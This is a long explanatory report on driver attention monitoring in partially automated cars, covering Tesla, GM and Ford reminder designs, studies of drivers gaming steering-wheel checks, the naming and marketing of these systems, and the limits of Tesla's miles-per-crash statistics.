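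A defender of partial automation could fairly argue from this that drivers focus their attention where they expect to need it. That works well for hazards with clear warning signs, such as rain or a queue of brake lights. But in San Antonio, the Ford's driver had little reason to expect a stationary car on the highway where the Honda had stopped. Drivers who match their attention to how difficult the road seems will be least attentive when something goes wrong on an easy one.

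### 3,858 reminders

When a reminder sounds, the driver may look back at the road for a moment, keep paying attention for the next few minutes, or learn the smallest action that stops the reminder and do only that. A carmaker that counts how often drivers respond will record all three as successes.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. At the time, Tesla used a torque sensor in the steering to judge attention, not the cabin camera. The researchers' own cameras filmed the driver, the screen and the road. Trained annotators reviewed the video frame by frame, noting the driver's eyes, hands and activities during each alert and for 10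 seconds before and after it.

Autopilot's reminders got stronger in four phases. It could skip some phases, depending on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road.

| Phase | On the screen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, text, flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
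| 3 | Red icon, light flashes faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon in the centre, notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down; lockout for the rest of the drive |

In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Judged by how quickly drivers responded, the reminders almost always worked. Drivers responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, and they were too slow to stop the alerts from escalating only 72 times, or less than 2% of cases.

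But drivers could respond to a reminder without looking at the road. Besides turning the steering wheel, they could clear the reminder by tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial on the wheel. About half the reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough. People who get a reminder every three miles, half of them while already holding the wheel, can reasonably conclude that a reminder only requires them to nudge the wheel.

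Between the first week and the fourth, drivers triggered 26% more first reminders per 1,000 miles, while the number of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had become much better at stopping the sequence early, and a reminder in the fourth week was therefore roughly 70% less likely to escalate than one in the first.

As the weeks passed, drivers spent more of the time during and around each alert looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. The researchers call the gaps between reminders "windows of opportunity" for other activities. They cite a study by Atwood and colleagues (2019), which found that after fairly brief exposure to a system, people develop an internal timer for when a reminder will come.

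It is hard to tell how much this matters for safety. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long ones with many short ones could be an improvement. Suppose a driver used to look away twice on a stretch of road, for 12 seconds each time, and triggered an escalation both times. He learns the timing and now looks away eight times for 4 seconds each. He no longer triggers escalations, and his longest lapse is a third of what it was, but he spends 32 seconds looking away instead of 24. If his glances at the road in between are too short for him to take in the traffic, he may be no safer. IIHS makes a similar point about frequent short lapses.

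The study analyzed video only from the periods around reminders, so it can't show how attentive the drivers were between them. It also had no comparison group whose cars gave no reminders. Those drivers might have been far less attentive, so the experiment doesn't show that reminders do nothing. Fourteen people, most of them men, are also too few to show how common the pattern is among owners.

Mueller is fairly hopeful. She takes the results as proof that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, and argues that better safeguards could turn that change into real attention. Drivers who learn to nudge the wheel because the car checks for it might also learn to watch the road if the car properly checked their eyes.

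The Ford crashes suggest that the check would have to be demanding. Both drivers had a camera pointed at them and received a reminder in the half-minute before the crash, yet neither reacted to the stopped traffic ahead. The recordings don't show whether the San Antonio driver had learned that short looks would reset the timer. He may just have been glancing up from the navigation screen, as any driver does. Either way, the timer gave him no reason to look for longer.

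### Louder alerts, lockouts and other ways to keep a driver involved

A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a silent icon. Mueller and colleagues cite Politis, Brewster and Pollick (2013) for the finding that people are more likely to respond when an alert uses several senses at once. This is why most systems add a sound or a vibration later in the sequence. They start with a mild alert because it is less annoying and because a startled driver might swerve or brake hard. As a result, the first phase, which in Autopilot was only visual, works best on drivers who are already looking at the screen or the road.

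Where the message appears may also matter. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when a Level 2 system switched itself off, drivers' glances at the road became shorter and they kept looking back and forth between the road and the instrument cluster, apparently to find out what the car was doing. Taking over from the system is harder than responding to an ordinary reminder. But drivers have to look away from the road to read any alert on the dashboard, and they lose time if there is a hazard ahead.

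In a separate survey by Mueller and her colleagues, regular users of these systems said reminders were only mildly annoying but emergency measures such as lockouts were far more unpleasant. Drivers who feel this way have a reason to respond before the last phase, even if they would otherwise ignore the chimes. The drop in escalations over the month is consistent with this.

The Tesla study recorded 16 lockouts. One driver went through the whole warning sequence and was locked out 12 times in a month, three others shared the remaining four lockouts, and ten drivers never had one. For most people, the threat of a lockout, or the tones that came before it, seems to have been enough to prevent one. The lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so it was a light penalty on a short trip. A longer suspension would be a heavier penalty for the driver with 12 lockouts, but the study tested only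 one length.

Earlier closed-track experiments by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) had also shown that some drivers stay disengaged long enough to trigger a lockout, which makes lockouts a useful last resort. This finding doesn't show that drivers are more attentive after a lockout, and Mueller and colleagues described that as an open question when they began their study. The number of lockouts in their study fell over the month, but one person accounted for three-quarters of them, so the trend depends heavily on that person's behavior.

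Some researchers have tried to keep drivers involved without reminders. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on steering systems that yield more easily when the driver turns the wheel. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and the driver can feel the imperfection, which discourages over-reliance and keeps him engaged. The NTSB considers this kind of design stronger than instructions and warnings, because those achieve so little. The design helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, because a driver with his hands in his lap can't feel the steering.

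### Forty-three videos of sleeping drivers

The most extreme form of not watching is sleep. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

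The 43 clips are good evidence that the behaviour exists, even if some are misleading, but they can't show how common it is. Calculating a rate would require the number of sleeping drivers and the number of miles driven with the system on, and the videos provide neither. Most drivers who fall asleep on a highway aren't filmed, so the true number could be far higher. But people post these videos because they are startling, and millions of attentive trips are never posted, so the clips could also make the behaviour seem more common than it is.

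For the same reasons, the 17 from 2026 don't establish a rising trend. More cars with the software, or more people looking for sleeping Tesla drivers after seeing earlier clips, would also produce more videos. People fell asleep at the wheel long before cars could steer themselves, so even a reliable rate would need to be compared with the rate in ordinary driving.

Individual clips can be hard to interpret. InsideEVs reported that some viewers thought a driver named Lim was asleep in her video. "Dude my eyes are open in this video", she replied. In another widely shared clip, of a woman nodding off in a Model X, Carscoops could not establish whether the car was running Full Self-Driving or Autopilot. The two use different software and may check on the driver differently, so a viewer can't tell which safeguard failed. A clip of a few seconds may also end before the reminders finish, and the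 car might have woken the driver or stopped soon afterwards.

Some drivers prevent the reminders from starting. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes owners who hang a folded banknote over the cabin camera or wear sunglasses to defeat the eye tracking. A shorter threshold or a louder chime won't help if the camera can't see the driver, unless the car responds to a blocked view by alerting the driver or refusing to steer.

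Krishnamoorthi also objected to the wording of the alert "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," which a Tesla can show when it detects signs of sleepiness. FSD needs an alert supervisor, but the message recommends it to a driver who has just shown signs of sleepiness, and doesn't tell him to pull over and rest. The best defence of the message would be that a tired person who is going to keep driving might be safer with the car's help than without it.

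## How did carmakers weigh reminders against convenience?

Tesla chose the wording of that drowsiness alert and, like every carmaker with a driver monitoring system, also has to choose how long a driver can look away before any alert appears. Allowing more time leaves more drivers looking at their phones, but a strict limit interrupts customers who paid for a more relaxing drive. Companies can change the limit in software after the sale, and Tesla has done so several times.

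### Tesla and the steering wheel

Autopilot's first checks on driver attention were loose. Before the Williston crash of May 2016, Autopilot kept steering even though the driver hardly ever put force on the wheel. Some Tesla developers had worried since 2015 that the safeguards were too weak, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

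Tesla tightened the checks after the crash. An update in September 2016 added hands-on-wheel detection and warning beeps, according to BGR's *Tesla's Autopilot Is Making Headlines Once Again For All The Wrong Reasons*. The Williston car was already measuring torque on the steering wheel in May, so the update probably changed how Autopilot responded when it detected none. By May 2018, Tesla had also added a lockout for drivers who ignored repeated warnings.

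But Tesla turned down stronger checks. The Journal reported that executives considered eye tracking and extra steering-wheel sensors before Autopilot's release and again after the 2016 crash. "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it," said one anonymous source quoted in Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018). Musk replied on Twitter that this was false and that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective. Green Car Reports cited a third reason from the Journal's investigation, that Musk had said drivers might find the additional warnings annoying.

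The three reasons are more closely related than they seem in the dispute. One worry was that eye tracking might not work for drivers of different heights. A camera that misreads tall drivers produces false alarms, which annoy people and cost money to fix. Musk's denial mentioned only eye tracking, so it did not explain the decision about the wheel sensors.

A Tesla spokesperson said the Autopilot team based its decisions on "what will improve safety and provide the best customer experience". Those aims conflict when a reminder is useful but unwelcome. Earlier that month, Musk had told analysts that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. If he was right, the drivers who most needed checking also had the most practice at passing the check, which took only a nudge of the wheel. The NTSB had already criticised this method as ineffective after the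 Williston crash. Green Car Reports noted that many other carmakers relied on similar torque sensors.

### "Elon mode"

On 26 July 2023, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about an Autopilot configuration that let people drive for extended periods without being prompted to apply torque to the wheel. CleanTechnica (2023) reported that the researcher who found it had nicknamed it "Elon mode". NHTSA (2023) worried that Tesla had introduced the feature to customers' cars and that more drivers might try to activate it now that the public knew about it.

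NHTSA attached a special order, a legal demand for information, with ten requests that Tesla had to answer under oath by 25 August. It asked how many cars had the software and how many had the setting switched on, with Tesla's engineering cars counted separately from customers' cars. It also asked how someone could turn the setting on and off, why Tesla had installed it outside its engineering fleet, which owners were eligible, and whether Tesla planned to enable it for customers within the next calendar year. Tesla also had to provide reports of any crashes or near-misses.

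NHTSA had good reason to separate these numbers. Trained test drivers might reasonably work without prompts while evaluating new software, but that wouldn't justify giving customers the same setting. Software sent to every car can also include the setting without turning it on, so a large number of installations wouldn't mean that many people were driving without prompts. The order shows what NHTSA wanted to find out, but it can't establish how many customers ever used the setting.

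A late or incomplete answer could cost Tesla up to $26,315 a day, capped at about $131.6 million for a related series of violations. At that daily rate, it would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap. The criminal penalties were a more serious threat, because falsifying or withholding information could bring up to 15 years in prison.

### A camera replaces the nudge

According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays reporting by Electrek, FSD drivers in the United States have been free to take their hands off the wheel at any speed since Tesla switched to monitoring them by cabin camera in 2024. Autopilot still required hands on the wheel. The year before the switch, NHTSA had demanded an explanation for cars that didn't prompt drivers to apply torque to the wheel. Tesla then made driving without those prompts a normal part of FSD.

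Musk had dismissed eye tracking as ineffective six years earlier, but the technology may have improved enough since to justify both decisions. The switch offered drivers fewer interruptions and a more relevant check. With a camera, the car can skip reminders for people who are already holding the wheel and still detect when someone is looking at a phone.

Carmakers can make reminders less annoying by removing false alarms, which doesn't reduce safety, or by letting drivers look away for longer, which is riskier. Elon Musk proposed the second at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. He complained that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said that Tesla would let drivers text within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics. He called texting "kind of the killer [application] because that's really what people want to do", according to Rogelberg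 (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*.

On 4 December, an X user asked Musk whether the latest version, FSD v14.2.1, allowed texting. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied. The camera still tracked drivers' eyes. Someone who looked at a phone for too long could get a warning and then a strike, and five strikes led to a suspension of FSD, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive*.

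It was unclear when the car would allow phone use. Electrek guessed that Tesla had relaxed the monitoring in stop-and-go traffic or at red lights. A published summary of Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025) describes almost the opposite, with no prompts in some traffic but alerts in heavy congestion. One informal test can't settle this, but an owner who read both accounts would have had little idea what to expect.

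Texting at the wheel was illegal in every state except Montana, and drivers were still responsible for the car because FSD was a Level 2 system. In the Model Y owner's manual, Tesla also told drivers not to use handheld devices while using Autopilot features. NHTSA later asked Tesla to explain Musk's post as part of an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, according to UA.News.

Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the month-long study of Tesla drivers, objected to the plan to rely on safety statistics. "Suddenly all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore," she told Rogelberg, because permission to text changes how the driver and the system work together. Tesla collected its crash record while its cars were telling drivers to watch the road. If those drivers caught nine out of ten of the system's mistakes, the record would reflect only the tenth,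 so it can't show what will happen when drivers are reading messages during the other nine.

Musk also had a financial reason to make FSD more appealing. One target in his $1 trillion pay package was 10 million active FSD subscriptions. At the American price of $99 a month, they would bring in almost $12 billion a year. Shortly before his December post, Tesla started offering North American owners a 30-day free trial of FSD.

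### Stricter reminders in Europe

Tesla has moved the other way in Europe, where it needs a regulator's approval to offer FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026. According to Electrek (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the car had to monitor their attention and gaze, warn them if they seemed inattentive, and temporarily disable the system if necessary.

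In November, the RDW approved tighter rules for cars with Tesla's newer HW4 computer. These cars will warn drivers sooner and record a full strike against anyone who is inattentive while the system carries out a manoeuvre. Drivers will also have to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h (81 mph). *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, links the changes to pressure from other governments. A week earlier, Finland's regulator had accepted the system but said it expected more measures to keep drivers attentive before any EU-wide approval. EU member states could vote on that approval on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group.

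Tesla decides when to send out the update. Once it does, some European drivers will have to hold the wheel at speeds where American Tesla drivers don't. Regulation seems a likelier explanation for this difference than camera quality, because Tesla needs the votes of European governments but can release software in the United States without prior approval.

### The bargain at General Motors and Ford

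General Motors introduced hands-free Super Cruise in Cadillac's 2018 CT6 sedan with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and face, while Tesla was still defending its torque sensor. Drivers could let go of the wheel, but only if they accepted the camera and stayed on roads the company had mapped. General Motors had to pay for the maps and for a camera in every equipped car.

This let General Motors make Super Cruise more convenient by adding roads to its map, without relaxing its attention checks. Drivers who rarely reach the edge of the map have little reason to resent that limit, although every new road has to suit the system. The camera caused other annoyances, including false warnings.

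General Motors and Ford both plan separate eyes-off systems for customers who want to look at a phone. In those systems, the car would watch the road instead of the driver. Musk's plan would let drivers look away but keep them responsible for noticing the system's mistakes.

Ford also allows hands-free driving only on approved highways and with a camera monitoring the driver, but it sells the feature by subscription. A BlueCruise subscriber who gets tired of the chimes can cancel and keep the hands-on version for free, and Ford loses the fee. If the driver had paid once for the feature, the carmaker would keep the money even if the driver stopped using it.

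That gives Ford a reason to keep reminders rare. A company worried about cancellations might well choose a timer as lenient as the one in BlueCruise 1.0. An engineer who only wanted to avoid false alarms might choose the same timer, so we can't infer Ford's motive from the design.

### Do reminders drive customers away?

Carmakers seem to have worried more than the evidence justifies that drivers wouldn't tolerate reminders, though the evidence is thin. The best support for their fear is the count of cars at dealerships, which found many lane-departure warnings switched off. But a driver can turn off a lane warning without losing anything he values. With partial automation, he usually can't turn off the attention reminders without also losing the automated steering, so he has much more reason to put up with them.

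The survey in which regular users called reminders only mildly annoying is somewhat reassuring, but it would have missed any drivers who found the reminders unbearable and stopped using the system.

The month-long Tesla study offers a better hint. The driver with the most lockouts had twelve, so the first eleven did not stop this person from turning Autopilot back on. A customer might have less patience, because this driver was in a study and wasn't paying for Autopilot.

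Some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026). They haven't abandoned it, but they are probably among its keenest users, and they were driving after Tesla had relaxed its reminders in the United States.

It is harder to tell whether stricter monitoring has reduced any carmaker's sales. Tesla changed its prices, free trials and software capabilities over the same years as its reminders, so a rise or fall in subscriptions could have several causes. Comparing subscriptions in the weeks just before and just after a change in the reminders alone would be more useful.

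In December 2025, while investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for figures that could also help test whether stricter reminders drive customers away. It requested monthly totals of the miles driven with the system engaged, not engaged and suspended, and asked whether the owners had bought FSD, subscribed to it or received a free trial. If subscribers' engaged miles dropped after Tesla made the reminders stricter and recovered after it loosened them, the fear of losing customers would look well founded. The suspended miles would show how often drivers had collected enough strikes to lose the feature.

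### The safety case for fewer reminders

Carmakers can also defend gentle reminders on safety grounds. If strict reminders annoy drivers into switching the assistance off, and driving with assistance is safer than driving without it, the reminders could cause more crashes than they prevent.

This argument depends on how often drivers switch the system off and how much more they crash without it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people crash twice per million miles without assistance, 1.2 times with assistance and loose reminders, and once with assistance and strict reminders. If strict reminders lead drivers to switch the system off for 10% of their miles, the average is 1.1 crashes, still fewer than with loose reminders. At 20% the two policies are equally safe, and beyond that loose reminders are safer. But if ordinary driving were as safe as assisted driving with strict reminders,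 switching the system off would not cause more crashes, and the argument would fail.

So a carmaker has to show that assistance makes driving considerably safer and that many drivers would give it up. Tesla said in 2018 that drivers of cars with Autopilot hardware were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. That figure covers cars with the hardware whether or not Autopilot was steering, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using the system.

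The argument is most convincing for a driver who is going to read a message whatever the car does. If FSD warns him, he can turn it off, read the message with nobody steering, and turn it on again. A car that let him read with FSD on would at least keep its lane. But it would also let drivers read who had left their phones alone because of the warnings, and there may be many more of them.

Carmakers could also argue that constant reminders encourage people to defeat the monitor. That may be true of some attentive drivers who keep getting false alarms. It doesn't fit the drivers described in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026), who post videos of themselves sleeping, working on laptops or playing games while the car drives. One boasted that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera on a trip he spent holding a game controller. A slightly longer timer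 would be no use to him, and these videos kept appearing after Tesla relaxed its American reminders.

Tesla has since added a safeguard that doesn't depend on the driver's response. FSD version 14.3.9, released in the United States on 4 September 2026, can steer, brake and accelerate to avoid an imminent crash when emergency braking alone may not be enough. It also uses the cabin camera to spot clear inattention, such as a driver reaching towards the back seat, according to Phonandroid's *Cette nouvelle fonction des Tesla surveille les conducteurs distraits*. The safeguard works even when the driver is steering, so it might help someone who has switched FSD off to read a message. Only drivers who have bought or subscribed to FSD get it, and Tesla hasn't disclosed how often it expects the car to intervene or how it handles false alarms.

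## How was hands-free driving sold, and did the claims hold up?

Drivers form expectations of what a car can do before they get their first attention reminder. Those expectations come from the product's name, commercials and published safety figures, all of which the carmaker controls. Surveys give fairly good evidence that some names lead people to expect too much. The evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is weaker, and Tesla's figures for miles driven per crash can't show whether it does.

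### What people infer from a name

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it criticised the name as well as the software. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) objected that "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control. Competitors generally used more modest words, such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together.

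NHTSA was judging the words themselves, but IIHS had already tested how drivers interpret them. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of five product names, picked at random, and answered questions about what would be safe to do while each system was on. The interviewers didn't name the carmaker or explain what the system could do, so any difference between the answers had to come from the names or from what people already knew about them.

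IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019) reported that 48% of people asked about the name Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with at most 33% for any other system name. About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap with Autopilot on, against 3% for the other systems. That belief is more alarming, but the difference is less certain because it rests on roughly 48 people against 24.

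Including "assist" in a system's name doesn't guarantee caution. Nissan's ProPilot Assist ranked second, with 33%, according to Digital Trends. Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura used, scored only 21% in IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022). Perhaps "pilot" raises expectations more than "assist" lowers them, though five names are too few to test the effect of single words.

People also underestimated Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, yet at least two-thirds of the people who heard its name did not think this would be safe. Teoh points out that a name alone can't teach anyone how to use a system.

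Tesla replied that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. The objection is fair, because owners have also seen the manual and the car's warning screens. But people who have never owned a Tesla borrow them, rent them and decide whether to buy one, and the name is among the first things they learn about the car.

### What owners believe

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) also surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, about 200 per system.

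| System | Comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving | Hands | Owners in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 53% | Off the wheel for long periods | Mostly men, most over 50 |
| Autopilot | 42% | On the wheel | Mostly men, a quarter under 35 |
| ProPILOT Assist | 12% | On the wheel | Men and women about equally, ages more evenly spread |

Over-reliance was highest among Super Cruise owners. If the name were the main cause, it should have been highest among Autopilot owners. With 200 people in each group, the gap between the two is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the gap between either group and ProPILOT Assist owners is much too large to be due to chance.

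Super Cruise owners drive for long stretches with their hands off the wheel and without incident, which may shape their expectations more than the name does. IIHS thinks design and marketing both probably contributed to those expectations, but warns that differences in age and sex may have influenced the answers. Someone who already wants a car that drives itself is also more likely to pay for Super Cruise than for a system that requires hands on the wheel.

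The question was also about comfort. A driver can know that he has to watch the road and still feel comfortable not doing it, so the 53% didn't all misunderstand the rules.

### What the commercials showed

In March 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy opened a hearing on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. She showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct a symphony while talking to children in the back, according to the Associated Press. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways, but the commercial makes light of the one duty they still have, which is to watch the road.

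Homendy objected that carmakers present these systems as safety improvements that free drivers to take their hands off the wheel and think about something else. Ford says that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and that the car monitors drivers to make sure they watch the road.

According to IIHS, General Motors' television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Clapping is allowed as long as the driver keeps looking ahead. But free hands are easier to film than supervision, because a driver supervising the car looks much like one who is daydreaming. A viewer can learn from the commercials that he may take his hands off the wheel, and hardly think about watching the road.

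Tesla's best-known video, from 2016, made a much bigger claim. It showed a car travelling from a house to an office car park. In on-screen text, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and added, "The car is driving itself." Musk tweeted that the car had needed "no human input at all". Bloomberg, which obtained internal emails, reported that he had told staff he would describe the video as a picture of future capabilities. Reuters later reported that Tesla's head of Autopilot software, testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, had called the video partly staged and said it was not intended as an accurate portrayal.

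It is hard to tell how much the marketing changed the way people drive, because the owners in the IIHS survey had both seen commercials and used the cars, and no experiment had shown the commercials to only one group. The cars themselves also inspire confidence. In its closing summary, NHTSA blamed how easily drivers can engage Autopilot and its high control authority, meaning how much of the steering it takes over and how strongly it resists the driver.

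Carmakers may also have misjudged what customers wanted. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that drivers were strongly interested in the technology but seemed to prefer versions that keep them involved in driving.

### Safety feature or convenience feature?

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said she often hears from manufacturers that automation is the solution to road deaths, and she told them to be very careful with such claims. There is good evidence for some of the technology in these cars. IIHS found that rear-end crashes fell by 50% when vehicles had both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. But Homendy cited 2024 IIHS research that found no reduction in crash rates from partial automation, and she called these systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

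Buyers can easily confuse the two because carmakers sell them in the same car, often with the same slogans. If a new model crashes less often than the old one, emergency braking may be the reason, even though the carmaker advertised the steering.

Insurance claims are one way to separate them. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, analyses claims from insurers, and the two institutes set out to measure how Level 2 systems affect claims, crashes, injuries and deaths. Researchers can use claims to compare cars that have a feature with similar cars that don't. Claims also include many collisions too minor to set off an airbag, and an insurer hears about them whether or not the car sends data to its manufacturer.

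But this kind of comparison can miss a real benefit if drivers seldom turn the feature on. In a study by IIHS and MIT, volunteers in a Volvo S90 with updated software used Pilot Assist for 20% of their freeway miles. If a third of a person's driving is on freeways, Pilot Assist would be steering for about 7% of all their miles. If it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, and crashes were spread evenly over all driving, total crashes would fall by only about 1.3%. Researchers would need a very large number of insurance claims to detect that. Ian Reagan of IIHS gave low use as one reason not to expect fewer crashes any time soon.

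The lack of a measured benefit leaves carmakers without good evidence for a safety claim, and it makes a large benefit per car unlikely at the levels of use that IIHS recorded. Partial automation could still improve safety while it is on.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's published figures seem to avoid the problem of low use, because the company can tell from a car's data whether Autopilot was on. Tesla compares the miles driven per crash with and without Autopilot, but this is not a direct measure of safety because the two sets of miles are not alike.

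The controlled-access highways that Autopilot is meant for have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic in the same lanes. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, so that with or without it, cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every 1 million miles elsewhere. Suppose also that drivers do 90% of their Autopilot miles on highways, but only 40% of their other miles.

| | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
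|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 90% | 0.325 | 3.1 million |
| Autopilot off | 40% | 0.70 | 1.4 million |

In this invented example, Autopilot looks more than twice as safe as manual driving even though it prevented no crashes. Comparing the two on highway miles alone would remove most of the error. Some would remain, because drivers tend to leave these systems off in heavy traffic and bad weather, so they drive more of the difficult highway miles manually.

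A comparison with the national average also introduces differences between drivers and between cars. The average includes teenagers and fifteen-year-old cars without emergency braking. Tesla owners drive newer cars with more safety equipment, and would probably crash less often than average even without Autopilot. Comparing Tesla owners' crash rates with the system on and off avoids this problem, but the two rates still come from different mixes of roads.

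The definition of a crash matters even more. According to NHTSA, Tesla usually gives its crash rates as miles per "pyrotechnic deployment", meaning that an explosive charge has fired an airbag, tightened a seat belt or raised the hood to protect a pedestrian. Most crashes are too mild to trigger one. In NHTSA's national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

Suppose a group of cars has one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and 18% of those crashes set off an airbag. The cars then have one airbag crash every 2.8 million miles. Comparing that figure with the police-reported crash rate of identical cars would make the first group look more than five times as safe. The distortion would be smaller for Tesla, which also counts crashes that trigger safety devices in the seat belts or hood.

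Tesla's count misses some crashes. A car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send its report, and a violent crash can destroy the antenna. NHTSA found crashes that happened while Autopilot was on but that Tesla had not learned about from the car's data, and it concluded that the true crash rate was uncertain. The count also depends on whether it includes crashes where the driver took over from Autopilot a second earlier.

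Not all of these errors favor Tesla. Most of the competitors that NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly through customer claims, so they may miss many that Tesla's cars would report. A simple count of reports could make Tesla look worse than its rivals just because it learns of more of its crashes. NHTSA examined individual crashes rather than relying on such a count, and asked how long the hazard had been visible and whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

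The agency had been less careful earlier, when it made a favourable safety claim for Autosteer from airbag and mileage data that ran to July 2016. Quality Control Systems Corp. went to court to get the data, found gaps in it, and disputed the claim in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019). If a before-and-after comparison is missing some of the miles driven before a feature's release but none of the crashes, the earlier period looks more dangerous than it was, and the feature is credited with an improvement that did not happen.

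### Do warnings cancel out a name?

Tesla argues that no customer depends on the name alone. In a court filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company said nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla's terms of use also describe the systems as driver assistance and leave the driver responsible, according to electrive's *No new Teslas in California for 30 days?* (2025).

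The telephone survey can't refute this, because the people who answered it heard the name without the warnings. The survey of owners is more of a problem for Tesla, because regular Autopilot users had presumably seen the statements many times, and 42% of them were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Tesla's own evidence supports the same conclusion, if Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* describes it correctly. A poll by an expert the company hired found that the names had left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Electrek is scathing about Tesla's case and doesn't give the wording of the questions, but Tesla had a strong incentive to commission a poll that would help it.

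Manuals are a weak way to correct a first impression. IIHS president David Harkey said in 2019 that Tesla's manual was clear about keeping hands on the wheel, but the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody". NTSB vice chairman Michael Graham made a similar complaint about the Ford crashes. Carmakers mention their systems' trouble with stationary vehicles only in the owner's manual, and many people don't read all of it.

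Even a personal explanation has limited effect. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class and asked them what the assistance features were doing. Half had first received a short introduction to the dashboard icons. The introduction helped them notice when lane centring had become inactive, but they often couldn't explain why. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. The experiment tested icons instead of names, so it is only indirect evidence about Tesla's warnings.

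Tesla could make a better argument from the two Ford crashes, in which the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part. If those drivers already knew the rules, they would have learned nothing new from a more modest name. The argument is weaker for Tesla's own cars. After the fatal Williston crash, the NTSB identified both over-reliance on Autopilot and a lack of understanding of it as dangers, according to Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements* (2018), a letter from consumer advocates to California officials. A name might also affect how much drivers trust the car, even if they know the rules. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups of new owners the same car and the same warnings and change only the name.

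### California's case against "Autopilot"

Officials had doubts about the name "Autopilot" almost from the start. By late 2016, Germany had told Tesla to stop using it in advertising, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, had questioned it in draft rules, according to The Herald's *Germany tells Tesla to stop using ‘Autopilot’ in its sales pitch*. In a May 2018 letter, the Center for Auto Safety asked the DMV to act and blamed two deaths on Tesla's marketing.

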